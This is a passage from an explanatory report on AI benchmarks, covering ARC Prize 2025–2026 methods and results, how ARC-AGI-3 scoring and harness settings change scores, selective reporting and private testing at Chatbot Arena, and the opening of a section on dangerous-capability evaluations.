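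The ARChitects came second in 2025 after changing the way their model writes an answer. An ordinary language model fills in a grid cell by cell from the top left and cannot go back to correct a mistake. The ARChitects switched to a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, which starts with every cell blank and can fill them in any order. It needs the size of the output grid before it starts. They also changed how the model encodes position, so that it treats a grid as two-dimensional instead of as a line of text, and fed the model's guesses back into it so that it could improve them.

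ARC Prize (2025) called this kind of repeated improvement a refinement loop and described it as the theme of the year. The term is broad enough to cover both a diffusion model that revises its cells and a commercial model that writes a program and tries again if the program fails.

### From trained guessers to agents

In the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs came first with 72.56%, and Chen came second. Skill at running a strong general model on limited hardware would explain both results better than a trick specific to coloured grids, because the two tracks use different hardware and very different tasks.

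Chen also won the $275,000 Grand Prize, which EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the first in ARC's history. ARC Prize offered it for the best written account of a solution, judged on six equally weighted criteria, and no longer required a score above 85%. First place on the leaderboard paid $75,000.

The leading methods had changed a lot between NVARC and Frieder's entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The copies of the model that write the entry's programs are agents, meaning each can save files, run code and look at the result before deciding what to do next.

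Having a model write programs for ARC was an old idea by then. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's examples. SOAR, which won second prize for papers in 2025, trained a model on its own attempts to write such programs. ARC Prize reports that it scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

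An attempt to extend SOAR to the harder ARC-AGI-2 set failed badly, however. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of work by two people, who reached 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two of 120 tasks. In the following year's contest, Frieder's program-writing agents solved more than 50 times as many tasks.

Most of the improvement probably came from the models, though the agents could also revise their programs more freely and Frieder's engineering surely helped. A weak model rarely writes a program that is close enough to repair, so more attempts help little. Nguyen and Trinh's comparison of models on identical hardware supports this explanation.

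### Fitting 176 billion parameters into 96 gigabytes

Frieder's model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was much too big for the four chips, and most of the methods that Frieder lists deal with that problem.

The model is a mixture of experts. Most of its parameters belong to parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. A rarely used expert takes almost no computing time but still takes up memory. Expert pruning deletes the experts that matter least for the task. The usual way to find them is to run the model on typical tasks and record which experts it uses.

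The next step was to store the remaining experts in three bits per weight instead of 16. Three bits can represent only eight levels, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the weights in a group lie between −0.7 and 0.7, the levels could be −0.7, −0.5, −0.3 and so on up to 0.7, and a weight of 0.34 would become 0.3. Each group has its own scale, which takes a little extra space.

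Storing 176 billion parameters at three bits each would take 66 of the 96 gigabytes and leave 30 free. At four bits each, they would take 88 and leave 8. The real figures differ because pruning removes some parameters and Frieder applied the three-bit format only to the experts. Still, going from four bits to three lets many more agents work at once, since each needs its own memory. Nguyen and Trinh ran short of memory for agents with their four-bit copy.

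Such coarse rounding damages a model, so Frieder then repaired it with quantization-aware distillation, which trains the compressed model to give the same next-token probabilities as the original on the same text. The rounding stays on during training, so the surviving weights can compensate for each other's rounding errors. Frieder did this before the contest run, on hardware outside the cap.

A model also keeps a working record of the conversation so far. This model uses sparse attention, which means it looks up only part of its earlier record at each step, so Frieder could move that record into the computer's ordinary memory and leave the chips' memory free. The software also kept an agent's record while the agent waited for a program to finish. Otherwise, the model would often have to reprocess the whole conversation. An agent with a 30,000-token history that ran 20 programs would then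 reprocess 600,000 tokens, many times more than it is likely to write.

To speed up the writing itself, Frieder used speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. It accepts the draft up to the first token it disagrees with and supplies the next token itself. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α, independently, and the draft has k tokens, the average number of tokens gained per pass is

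(1 − αᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and k = 4, this comes to 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model, compared with one in ordinary decoding. The speed-up is less than 3.4-fold because drafting and checking also take time. In the standard form of the method, the output has the same probabilities as if the large model had written everything alone. Frieder trained the small model on recordings of the agents at work, because more accurate drafts have more tokens accepted.

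Because the recordings preserved the exact tokens and the probability the model had given each one, Frieder could also use them to improve the model by reinforcement learning without rerunning the agents each time. One of the final ARC-AGI-2 submissions used the improved weights from the start. Its counterpart for ARC-AGI-3 switched to them after six hours of a nine-hour run, perhaps so that a bad update could affect only the last third.

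### Playing the hidden games

On ARC-AGI-3, Frieder's agents try a few moves at a time to test a guess about a game's rules. They write down the rules they have confirmed, the guesses they have ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. They keep these notes when the conversation gets too long and the software has to start a new one. Frieder did not use the method that won in 2024 and 2025, training weights on the test tasks, so the agents learn during the run only by writing text and code.

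Tufa Labs had used a similar approach for The Duck, the program that won the first of two mid-contest prizes for ARC-AGI-3 in June. The Duck turns the state of the game into Python variables and lets a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model write code that inspects the board and makes moves. According to ARC Prize, the model can choose to view the board as a picture, as raw characters or through a tool that picks out regions. When the conversation gets too long, the program drops the oldest messages.

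The second and third entries used Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google. They showed it pictures of the board and asked for the next move in a fixed format. The third entry had many additional components, including one that proposed several moves and another that chose between them, but its best run had them all switched off. Tufa had also found that hand-made tools made its model play worse.

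*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues the opposite. The team behind it began with scores between 0.00 and 0.27, using a model that kept restarting games without working out the goal. After giving the model a more structured view of the board, among other changes, they report a score of 16.53 on the hidden games. But their last submission also changed how the program handled its memory, so the structured view may explain only part of the improvement.

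That score was 13.7 times that of The Duck, June's first prize winner, so The Duck scored about 1.2. By the end of the contest, Tufa Labs had reached 72.56%. New tools could account for some of this rise, but newer open-weight models had also come out over the summer, and Tufa had attributed its earlier gains to better base models.

### Very small systems

At the other extreme, some researchers have asked how much of ARC a program can solve with hardly any training or hardware.

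The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has about 7 million parameters, or less than a five-hundredth of NVARC's language model. It keeps a current answer y and a scratchpad z, both of them lists of numbers, and updates them again and again with the same small network f:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated several times

y ← f(y, z)

Here x is the puzzle. The network first revises its scratchpad using the puzzle and the current answer, then revises the answer. During training it gets feedback after each round, so it learns to improve wrong answers as well as produce right ones. Using the same small network many times allows it to carry out a long calculation, which partly makes up for its size.

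CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, has no training data apart from the puzzle in front of it. For each puzzle it trains a new, tiny network to describe all the known grids as briefly as possible. The quantity it reduces is roughly

L(network) + L(grids | network)

where the first term is the length of a description of the network and the second is the length of whatever the network fails to predict. Listing a ten-by-ten grid in ten colours cell by cell takes about 332 bits. If the network captures the rule, it can predict most of the grid and needs far fewer. The program then reads off the network's prediction for the missing output.

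Case and Danger's search program AlexNot, which uses no neural network, also looks for short descriptions. It writes small, human-readable programs, keeps those that best balance accuracy against length, and varies them to produce the next generation. Pattern-matchers that look for features such as objects and symmetries guide the search.

| System | Trained beforehand on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost or time |
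|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC-style puzzles | About 45% | About 8% | About $2.10 per ARC-AGI-2 task |
| Vakde's model | Nothing | 44% | 7% | $0.67 for all of ARC-AGI-1's public tasks |
| CompressARC | Nothing | 20–34% | About 4% | About 20 minutes a puzzle on a gaming chip |
| AlexNot | Nothing | – | 13.33% | $0.000035 per task |

ARC Prize reports the scores for the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC, and the other two scores come from the developers' own runs on public tasks. Developers can study those tasks while they build a system, which matters most for AlexNot because its developers wrote the pattern-matchers themselves. AlexNot's 13.33% is close to the third-place private score of 2025 but well below NVARC's, although Case and Danger describe it as level with the top three. Its score might be lower on private tasks.

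A model with few parameters can still need a lot of compute. The Tiny Recursive Model cost about ten times as much per puzzle as NVARC's entry when ARC Prize tested it, probably because the figure includes its training. CompressARC takes 20 minutes a puzzle, so if each chip solved one puzzle at a time, the contest's 240 puzzles would take 80 chip-hours, and the cap allows 48. Vakde's model shows that a better design can greatly reduce the compute needed. Like CompressARC, it does all its training at test time. It trains on the public training puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles together, with a learned label for each puzzle so that the network can share what it learns between them.

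So far these systems have been more useful as parts of larger entries than on their own. NVARC's winning program included a component based on the Tiny Recursive Model. AlexNot processes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on the contest's machine, which leaves nearly all of the allowed run time for other methods. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's program and scored 31.53% on the leaderboard, compared with 27.64% for NVARC alone the year before. The gain is only four or five tasks, so some of it may be luck.

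### Winning at olympiad mathematics

The mathematics contests have followed a similar course. The Numina team won the first Olympiad progress prize in 2024 by solving 29 of the 50 problems, seven more than the runner-up. It first trained DeepSeekMath, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write out solutions in words. It then trained the model to mix reasoning with short Python programs, using examples the team had produced with GPT-4.

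In the contest, the program made 48 parallel attempts at each problem. Whenever an attempt produced code, the program ran it and pasted in the result, including any error message, so the model could correct itself. After up to four rounds of this, the program submitted the most common answer.

Voting works because correct attempts give the same answer, while wrong ones tend to give different answers. If 30% of attempts reach the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the right answer gets about 14 of the 48 votes and the next most common gets at most about five. Voting does not help when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

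NVIDIA's NemoSkills team won the second prize in 2025 with 34 out of 50. The problems were harder that year, so the five-point gain understates the improvement. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on millions of long solutions written by much larger open models, mainly DeepSeek-R1. NVARC used large models in a similar way later that year.

The team's other methods were meant to save time. The team stored the weights in eight bits, used speculative decoding, and stopped working on a problem once enough attempts had produced the same answer. Stopping early on easy problems left more of the five hours for hard ones.

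### Did the cap produce new ideas?

ARC Prize began in 2024 as an experiment to test whether artificial general intelligence needs new ideas. Its top goal for 2026 is to increase the number of researchers exploring new ideas. The compute cap is supposed to help by preventing entrants from spending more on compute instead.

The restrictions clearly influenced which methods people worked on in the 2024 contest, which is the best evidence that a compute cap has this effect. Capped teams used test-time training and matched entrants who had about a thousand times the compute and used it to have commercial models write programs.

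The ban on internet access may have mattered more than the size of the compute budget. Entrants in the capped contest had to use open-weight models because their programs ran offline. Test-time training also requires access to a model's weights, which the companies selling the strongest models did not provide. A contest with unlimited hardware but no internet access might have produced much the same method.

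Test-time training also predates the contest. Yu Sun and colleagues had published it for image recognition by 2020. The ARC teams adapted it to a new use and showed that it worked far better there than most people expected, which is a real contribution, though a smaller one than the claim about new ideas suggests.

It is hard to credit the compute cap with the tiny models, though they look more original. The Tiny Recursive Model simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier design whose developers were not competing for the prize. ARC Prize rewarded the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC through its paper awards, which do not depend on leaderboard rank. ARC Prize received 47 papers for these awards in 2024, 90 in 2025, and 708 in 2026. Many of them may contain little that is new, but the awards give researchers a reason to enter a promising method that scores 8%, when the leaderboard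 prizes offer almost none.

The rule that winners must publish their code has also helped later teams a great deal. NVARC built on the ARChitects' method. A year later, Case and Danger combined NVARC's program with their own, and Nguyen and Trinh thank the makers of NVARC and of the Qwen models for releasing their code and weights. Without that rule, each team would have had to rediscover what the last winner knew, and the cap would have slowed them down.

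The largest gains came mostly from existing methods: stronger pretrained models, practice data written by larger models, and software that uses the hardware more efficiently. ARC Prize encourages the use of stronger models by supplying a template that runs OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and two of the three June winners started from that template. A competitor under a cap usually has a better chance of winning by waiting for a stronger pretrained model, such as the next Qwen release, than by inventing a new learning method.

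ARC Prize's view was that accuracy was a matter of engineering and efficiency a matter of science. The 2026 results support the claim about accuracy. Whether they support the claim about efficiency depends on what efficiency includes. If efficiency means the cost of a run, it improved greatly in 2026, and most of the known causes look like engineering and pretraining done by others.

If efficiency means learning from little data, as in Chollet's definition of intelligence, the problem is still largely open. The best known model trained from scratch in 2026 scored less than half as high as the leading entries on ARC-AGI-2. A cap on run-time compute does little to reward work on this problem, because it doesn't count the compute used for pretraining. A contest meant to encourage such work would have to limit training as well, or rank systems trained from scratch separately.

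## How far do rules on memory, tools and reporting change a score?

An organiser who hides the problems and caps the hardware still has to decide what a program may remember between steps, which tools it may use, and how many of its attempts count. These choices have a limited effect on the score for a grid puzzle that takes one answer, but a much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, where a program may need hundreds of moves to finish a game. In September 2026, the same model scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on how its testers handled its memory.

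### From moves to a score

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has some combination of five keys, an undo button and the ability to click a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The screen shows no words or numbers. Levels come in a fixed order, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score compares the program's moves with those of people playing the same game for the first time. As *ARC-AGI-3* explains, ten members of the public tried each game. For every level, the designers ranked the people who finished it by number of actions and took the middle person's count as the human baseline. If four people finished, they took the third. A program's score on a level is

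S = min(1.15, h / a)²

The score is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the program took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the program needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. Without squaring, the score would be 10%, which the designers thought too generous for a program that was mostly trying things out.

Scoring counts only actions that affect the game, so a program can write its own simulation of the game and plan inside it without losing credit. Software that helps a model plan can therefore raise the model's score even if the model is no better at learning the game's rules.

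Later levels count for more, because a program may get through an early one by luck. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A five-level game might go like this:

| Level | Share of the game | Human actions | Program's actions | Level score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 6.7 points |
| 2 | 2/15 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 12.8 points |
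| 4 | 4/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0 points |

The program finishes four of the five levels and scores 29.5%. Even at top speed it could not have scored more than 66.7%, because a second cap limits the game score to the combined weight of the levels completed. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

The designers say they cap the score for a single level at 115%, but their formula squares 1.15, which makes the cap 132%. The difference affects programs that are faster than people on most levels. Suppose a program reaches the cap on the first four levels and takes twice the human number of actions on the fifth. It scores 85% with the 115% cap and 96.5% with the 132% cap. With either cap, extra speed on some levels can make up for slowness on others, so a program that scores 100% in total has finished every level but may not have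 matched people on each one.

To save money, the testers also stop a program once it uses five times the baseline on a level. The designers call the effect on scores negligible, since a program that slow could earn at most 4% of the level's credit. That is true for the level itself, but the levels come in order. If stopping ends the game, a program that learns slowly at first and then improves would also lose the credit for all the later levels.

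The human baseline is also more demanding than it sounds. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Both figures can be true because the baseline for each level comes only from people who finished it, while a player who gives up scores zero on every remaining level.

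### Why ARC Prize began with a plain harness

At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize gave every commercial model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

ARC Prize knew that better software around the model, called a harness, could raise its score a great deal. It had paid researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from a group at Duke University let the model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

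ARC Prize concluded from this that the model could read the grids and send valid moves, since it played the first game almost perfectly once it had the right help. It also concluded that a harness that works on some games may fail on others, so its score is weak evidence of general ability.

The example doesn't fully support the second conclusion. Opus jumped to 97.1% on a game that was not among the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness did carry over to at least one unfamiliar game. The result could equally mean that Opus needed a better memory in the first game and had some other weakness in the second. Later events somewhat favour that reading. Alexis Fox, the first author of the Duke work, and colleagues won first place in the 2026 paper awards. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, their method gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search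 that history with code.

ARC Prize's more basic reason for the plain harness was that it wants the leaderboard to show how models handle problems nobody prepared them for. If a programmer who has studied the games writes good strategies into the harness, the score partly reflects the programmer's work.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The July results were 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

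### OpenAI changes two settings

OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.78% hard to believe, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games. It published its explanation on 29 July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

A reasoning model usually writes a long private text before it replies. ARC Prize's harness discarded this text after every move. GPT-5.6 could still see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the reasoning behind its moves, so it had to work out much of the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

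The 175,000-character limit holds at most about 42 pictures of the board, since each picture has 4,096 cells, and it covers fewer moves if a move triggers an animation. People take about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game. A model that took as many actions would no longer have access to the start of that level by the time it reached the end.

OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the software summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. OpenAI uses both features in its own products. With these changes, GPT-5.6's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

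OpenAI ran this test itself and had an obvious stake in the result. It also reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so the figures don't show which mattered more. But the explanation is specific, anyone could repeat the test on the public games, and ARC Prize's later results were consistent with it.

The comparison with Anthropic is weaker because the two scores come from different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the new 38.3%, from the public games, with Opus 5's 30.2%, from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-5.6, 13.3% and 7.78%, show that the choice of games alone could change a score by several points.

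ARC Prize first defended its approach, saying that settings specific to one company would make comparisons less fair. Chollet then said that general settings were acceptable if a company had developed them for other purposes and offered them to all its customers, but that a harness made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, was not. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but was willing to accept this if testers reported the settings and costs clearly.

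It is unclear how fair the July ranking was. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, some of Opus 5's 22-point lead came from the way ARC Prize connected to the two models.

### One model, two scores

By September ARC Prize was reporting two conditions for ARC-AGI-3. In the Standard condition, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter condition, the harness uses the company's own features for long conversations, which for OpenAI means the two settings from July. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning:

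| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points. When it solved a game at the same reasoning setting under both conditions, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time.

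The bottom row is the most puzzling because, with reasoning turned off, the model should have little private thinking to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Most of that gain presumably came from how the adapter keeps and summarises the history of the game. In the Standard condition, Astra also scored twice as high with reasoning off as at the low setting. Possibly the model reasons in its visible reply when reasoning is off, and that reply carries over to the next move, whereas at the low setting it reasons privately and the result is lost. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

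With the adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even when they eventually won. It now thinks leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

The two conditions quickly got mixed up in public. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6's 7.8% with the plain harness. The fairer comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in two months.

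### How the ranking changes

By December three leading models had scores under both conditions. Faisal gives all of these scores except one for Claude Fable 5.2, which comes from ARC Prize's results page. That page doesn't list the condition, but its scores for the other two models match their adapter scores, so Fable's is probably an adapter score too.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
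|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The Standard scores separate the models clearly, with Fable leading by 11 points. GPT-6.2 comes first with the adapter, but those scores are too close to give much of a ranking. First and last place are 2.5 points apart, or about one and a half games out of 55, and Fable leads Gemini by a fraction of one game.

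The single column on the results page combines scores from different test conditions. Its July entries come from the plain harness, while several of its autumn entries come from the adapter. The rise of OpenAI's models from 7.78% in July to 100% in November is therefore partly due to the change in test conditions. On the plain harness, their score rose to 70.3%.

### What each condition measures

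The Standard condition tests whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. Every model uses the same interface, so no company benefits from better supporting software. The condition is a sensible way to compare models, and it also shows how a model would do inside simple software written by someone else.

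An identical interface doesn't affect all models equally. OpenAI trains its models to continue from their earlier private reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. A model that habitually writes good notes in its replies loses less when its reasoning is deleted. The comparison with people is also less direct than ARC Prize suggests, because the human testers had no scratch pad or code but could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

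With the adapter, the test measures something closer to the product a customer can use, so the score is more relevant to anyone asking what a model can do in practice. But outsiders can't inspect everything that contributes to that score. OpenAI does not show ARC Prize the reasoning that the adapter preserves, and ARC Prize has no direct way to check Chollet's condition that such features were not developed with ARC-AGI-3 in mind. The condition was easy to accept in July, when the features already existed in OpenAI's products, but it will get harder to apply as companies revise those features with the benchmark in mind.

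The boundary between a model and its harness also moves over time. Researchers first used chain-of-thought prompting from outside the model to make it write out its steps before answering. OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 expect commercial models to absorb the best ideas from harness research in the same way. A company can also already run tools behind its interface without testers seeing them. A rule against harnesses is therefore more reliable at excluding help added by outsiders than help added by the company.

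### Why the prize contest allows tailored harnesses

On Kaggle, ARC Prize lets entrants build any software they like around a model. The first milestone winner, The Duck, has its model write and run Python code, much as the Duke harness does. ARC Prize would not give a company's model the same help on the Verified Leaderboard, where it publishes the scores it has checked itself, even if the company asked.

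The contest is meant to reward methods that other people can reuse. All entrants have the same hardware and the same choice of open-weight models, so the harness is a large part of what a team contributes. A harness that only worked on the public games would do badly, because the hidden games are designed to be different. The Verified Leaderboard is instead meant to measure what a model can do without preparation, so its scores would be misleading if somebody had built the harness after studying the games.

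ARC Prize puts the two kinds of result on the same chart, but its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels the contest entries as purpose-built systems. The label matters because Tufa Labs' winning score of 72.56% is slightly higher than GPT-6.2's in the Standard condition. That doesn't mean Tufa's open-weight model is as good as GPT-6.2, since Tufa had months to prepare its software for these games and GPT-6.2 had a two-line prompt.

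Frieder's entry gives some idea of how much preparation can add to a score. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open-weight Qwen model. The highest score on ARC Prize's list for any model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is 5.81%. The harness does not explain the whole gap, because the models differ and Frieder also trained the Qwen model further, but much of the advantage probably came from the notes and scripts that the agents keep during a game.

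Frieder's agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose software for coding agents, so only part of the software was specific to the contest. Chollet's distinction would allow Codex by itself but not instructions about testing a game's rules with short series of moves. Most harnesses combine general software with contest-specific instructions, so somebody has to judge each case.

### One run or the best of several

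Reporting rules can change a score even when the model, the games and the harness stay the same. ARC Prize Foundation's single-run rule keeps costs down and stops a company from asking for another try after an unlucky result. It also leaves readers with no measure of how much a score would vary if the foundation repeated the test.

Testing a model at several reasoning settings reintroduces some selection of the best result. If six settings were equally good and repeated runs typically varied by 3 points, the best of the six scores would be almost 4 points too high on average. Astra's 99.9% is the best of six adapter runs, and the others ranged from 96.7% to 98.6%. Readers can see this in the full table ARC Prize published, but not in a headline that gives only the top figure. OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, according to TNW, and the published version gave 99.99%. The draft figure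 matches the run at maximum reasoning, so OpenAI seems to have switched to its best run and rounded the score up.

Keeping the better result for each game has a larger effect. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and plans with it. The team first ran every public game with Claude Opus 4.8, then used the stronger Claude Fable 5 to rerun the games that scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game.

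Suppose a system solves any given game 70% of the time. If its developers rerun each failure once and keep the better result, they will report 91%, because a game now counts as failed only if both attempts fail:

1 − 0.3² = 0.91

Zeng and colleagues stated their rule openly and fixed it in advance, and giving a stronger model a second attempt is a reasonable design for a product. But the rule depends on the score of the first attempt, which a program playing a hidden game would not know. The human testers also had only one attempt at each game. The 98.98% result is therefore not comparable with a single-run score, though it leaves little doubt that the harness helps. GPT-5.6 reached 95.35% under a similar rule, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's own run on the same games.

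Companies also revise scores after publishing them. TNW, citing an investigation by Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its GPT-6 announcement. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% during the day and later returned to 4.2%. GPT-5.6's score on a test of software attacks doubled to 11.5%, a figure from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, saw last-minute changes as normal and proposed that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a score. Such explanations would take very little effort and would confirm or dispel most suspicions.

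### Who gets listed

A small company with an excellent model may have no way to get an official score on the Verified Leaderboard because of the revenue threshold of $10 million a month. It can publish its code and hope the foundation's board considers the result exceptional enough to check, but a company that sells access to a private model would be giving away its product.

Everyone else can submit to ARC Prize's separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts general-purpose systems that other people can reproduce. Entrants report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores, which come from the public games. When the designers announced the list in the spring, they warned readers not to treat its scores as progress towards general intelligence. The list is most useful for finding methods and does not reliably show which system is best.

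When the foundation tests an unreleased model, it publishes the result within 30 days of the model's release, so results for versions that are never released stay private. Its policy also sets no limit on how many unreleased versions it will test for one company. There is no evidence that any company has exploited this, and the expense of each run discourages it.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

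Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type any question, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. It has no fixed test set to leak, because visitors bring their own questions. The site converts the votes into ratings. A model with a lead of d points should win a share of its contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

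*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests. The Arena let selected companies test unreleased models under code names and then publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 private variants in the months before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Singh and colleagues argued that choosing the best of so many scores inflates a company's rating. They tried it themselves by entering two identical copies of one model, which ended up 17 points apart.

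The size of this effect depends on how the variants differ. After 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest-rated one would score about 13 points too high by luck. That error could move a model several places in a crowded ranking, but it would shrink as new votes arrived after the release. If the variants differ, the company also learns which style of answer the Arena's visitors prefer. The resulting gain would not shrink with more votes, but it might not help people who use the model for other purposes.

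Singh and colleagues found other advantages for large companies. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mixture with more Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain on the Arena itself could be smaller. They also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

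The Arena's operators replied that the study contained factual errors and a flawed simulation. They said that any developer could submit models for testing, and that those who submitted fewer were not being treated unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. This last argument has some force for readers who only want to choose a chatbot, but judging how far to trust the winning score requires knowing how many other models the company discarded. The operators could publish that number without naming the models.

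An experimental version of Llama 4, which Meta had adjusted for conversation, reached second place on the Arena. The model Meta released was different and later ranked 32nd. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged its results, according to TNW.

The operators tightened their policy after the Llama 4 affair to make results more reproducible. After the study, they promised a new method for deciding how often each model appears. Neither change limited the number of private variants. Singh and colleagues had proposed a public limit, such as three per company, and a ban on withdrawing scores after a test.

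Kaggle addresses the same problem by limiting how many final entries a team can choose. A team with two equally good and unrelated final entries gains on average about 0.6 standard errors from luck, while a company that picks the best of 27 after seeing all the scores gains about 2.

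## How do dangerous-capability evaluations keep their test items restricted?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The company that built the model uses the score to decide whether to release it and with what restrictions, so a wrong score can do more harm than one in a prize competition, where scores determine who wins money.

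### What the results decide

Large AI developers publish frameworks that define levels of dangerous ability and the precautions required at each. In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It rates a model Critical if the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work without human intervention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, rates Astra High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity. Because of Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI had to add safeguards even for internal use, and it paused internal work that did not yet meet them.

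Anthropic sets similar thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added a category of tracked levels.

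Test scores are only part of the evidence for these decisions. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that the model might reach CB-2 came from exercises with human experts and from one automated test. Anthropic released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that pass requests for advanced biology research to an older model, and planned to give vetted researchers access to its full abilities.

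### Two reasons to hide the questions

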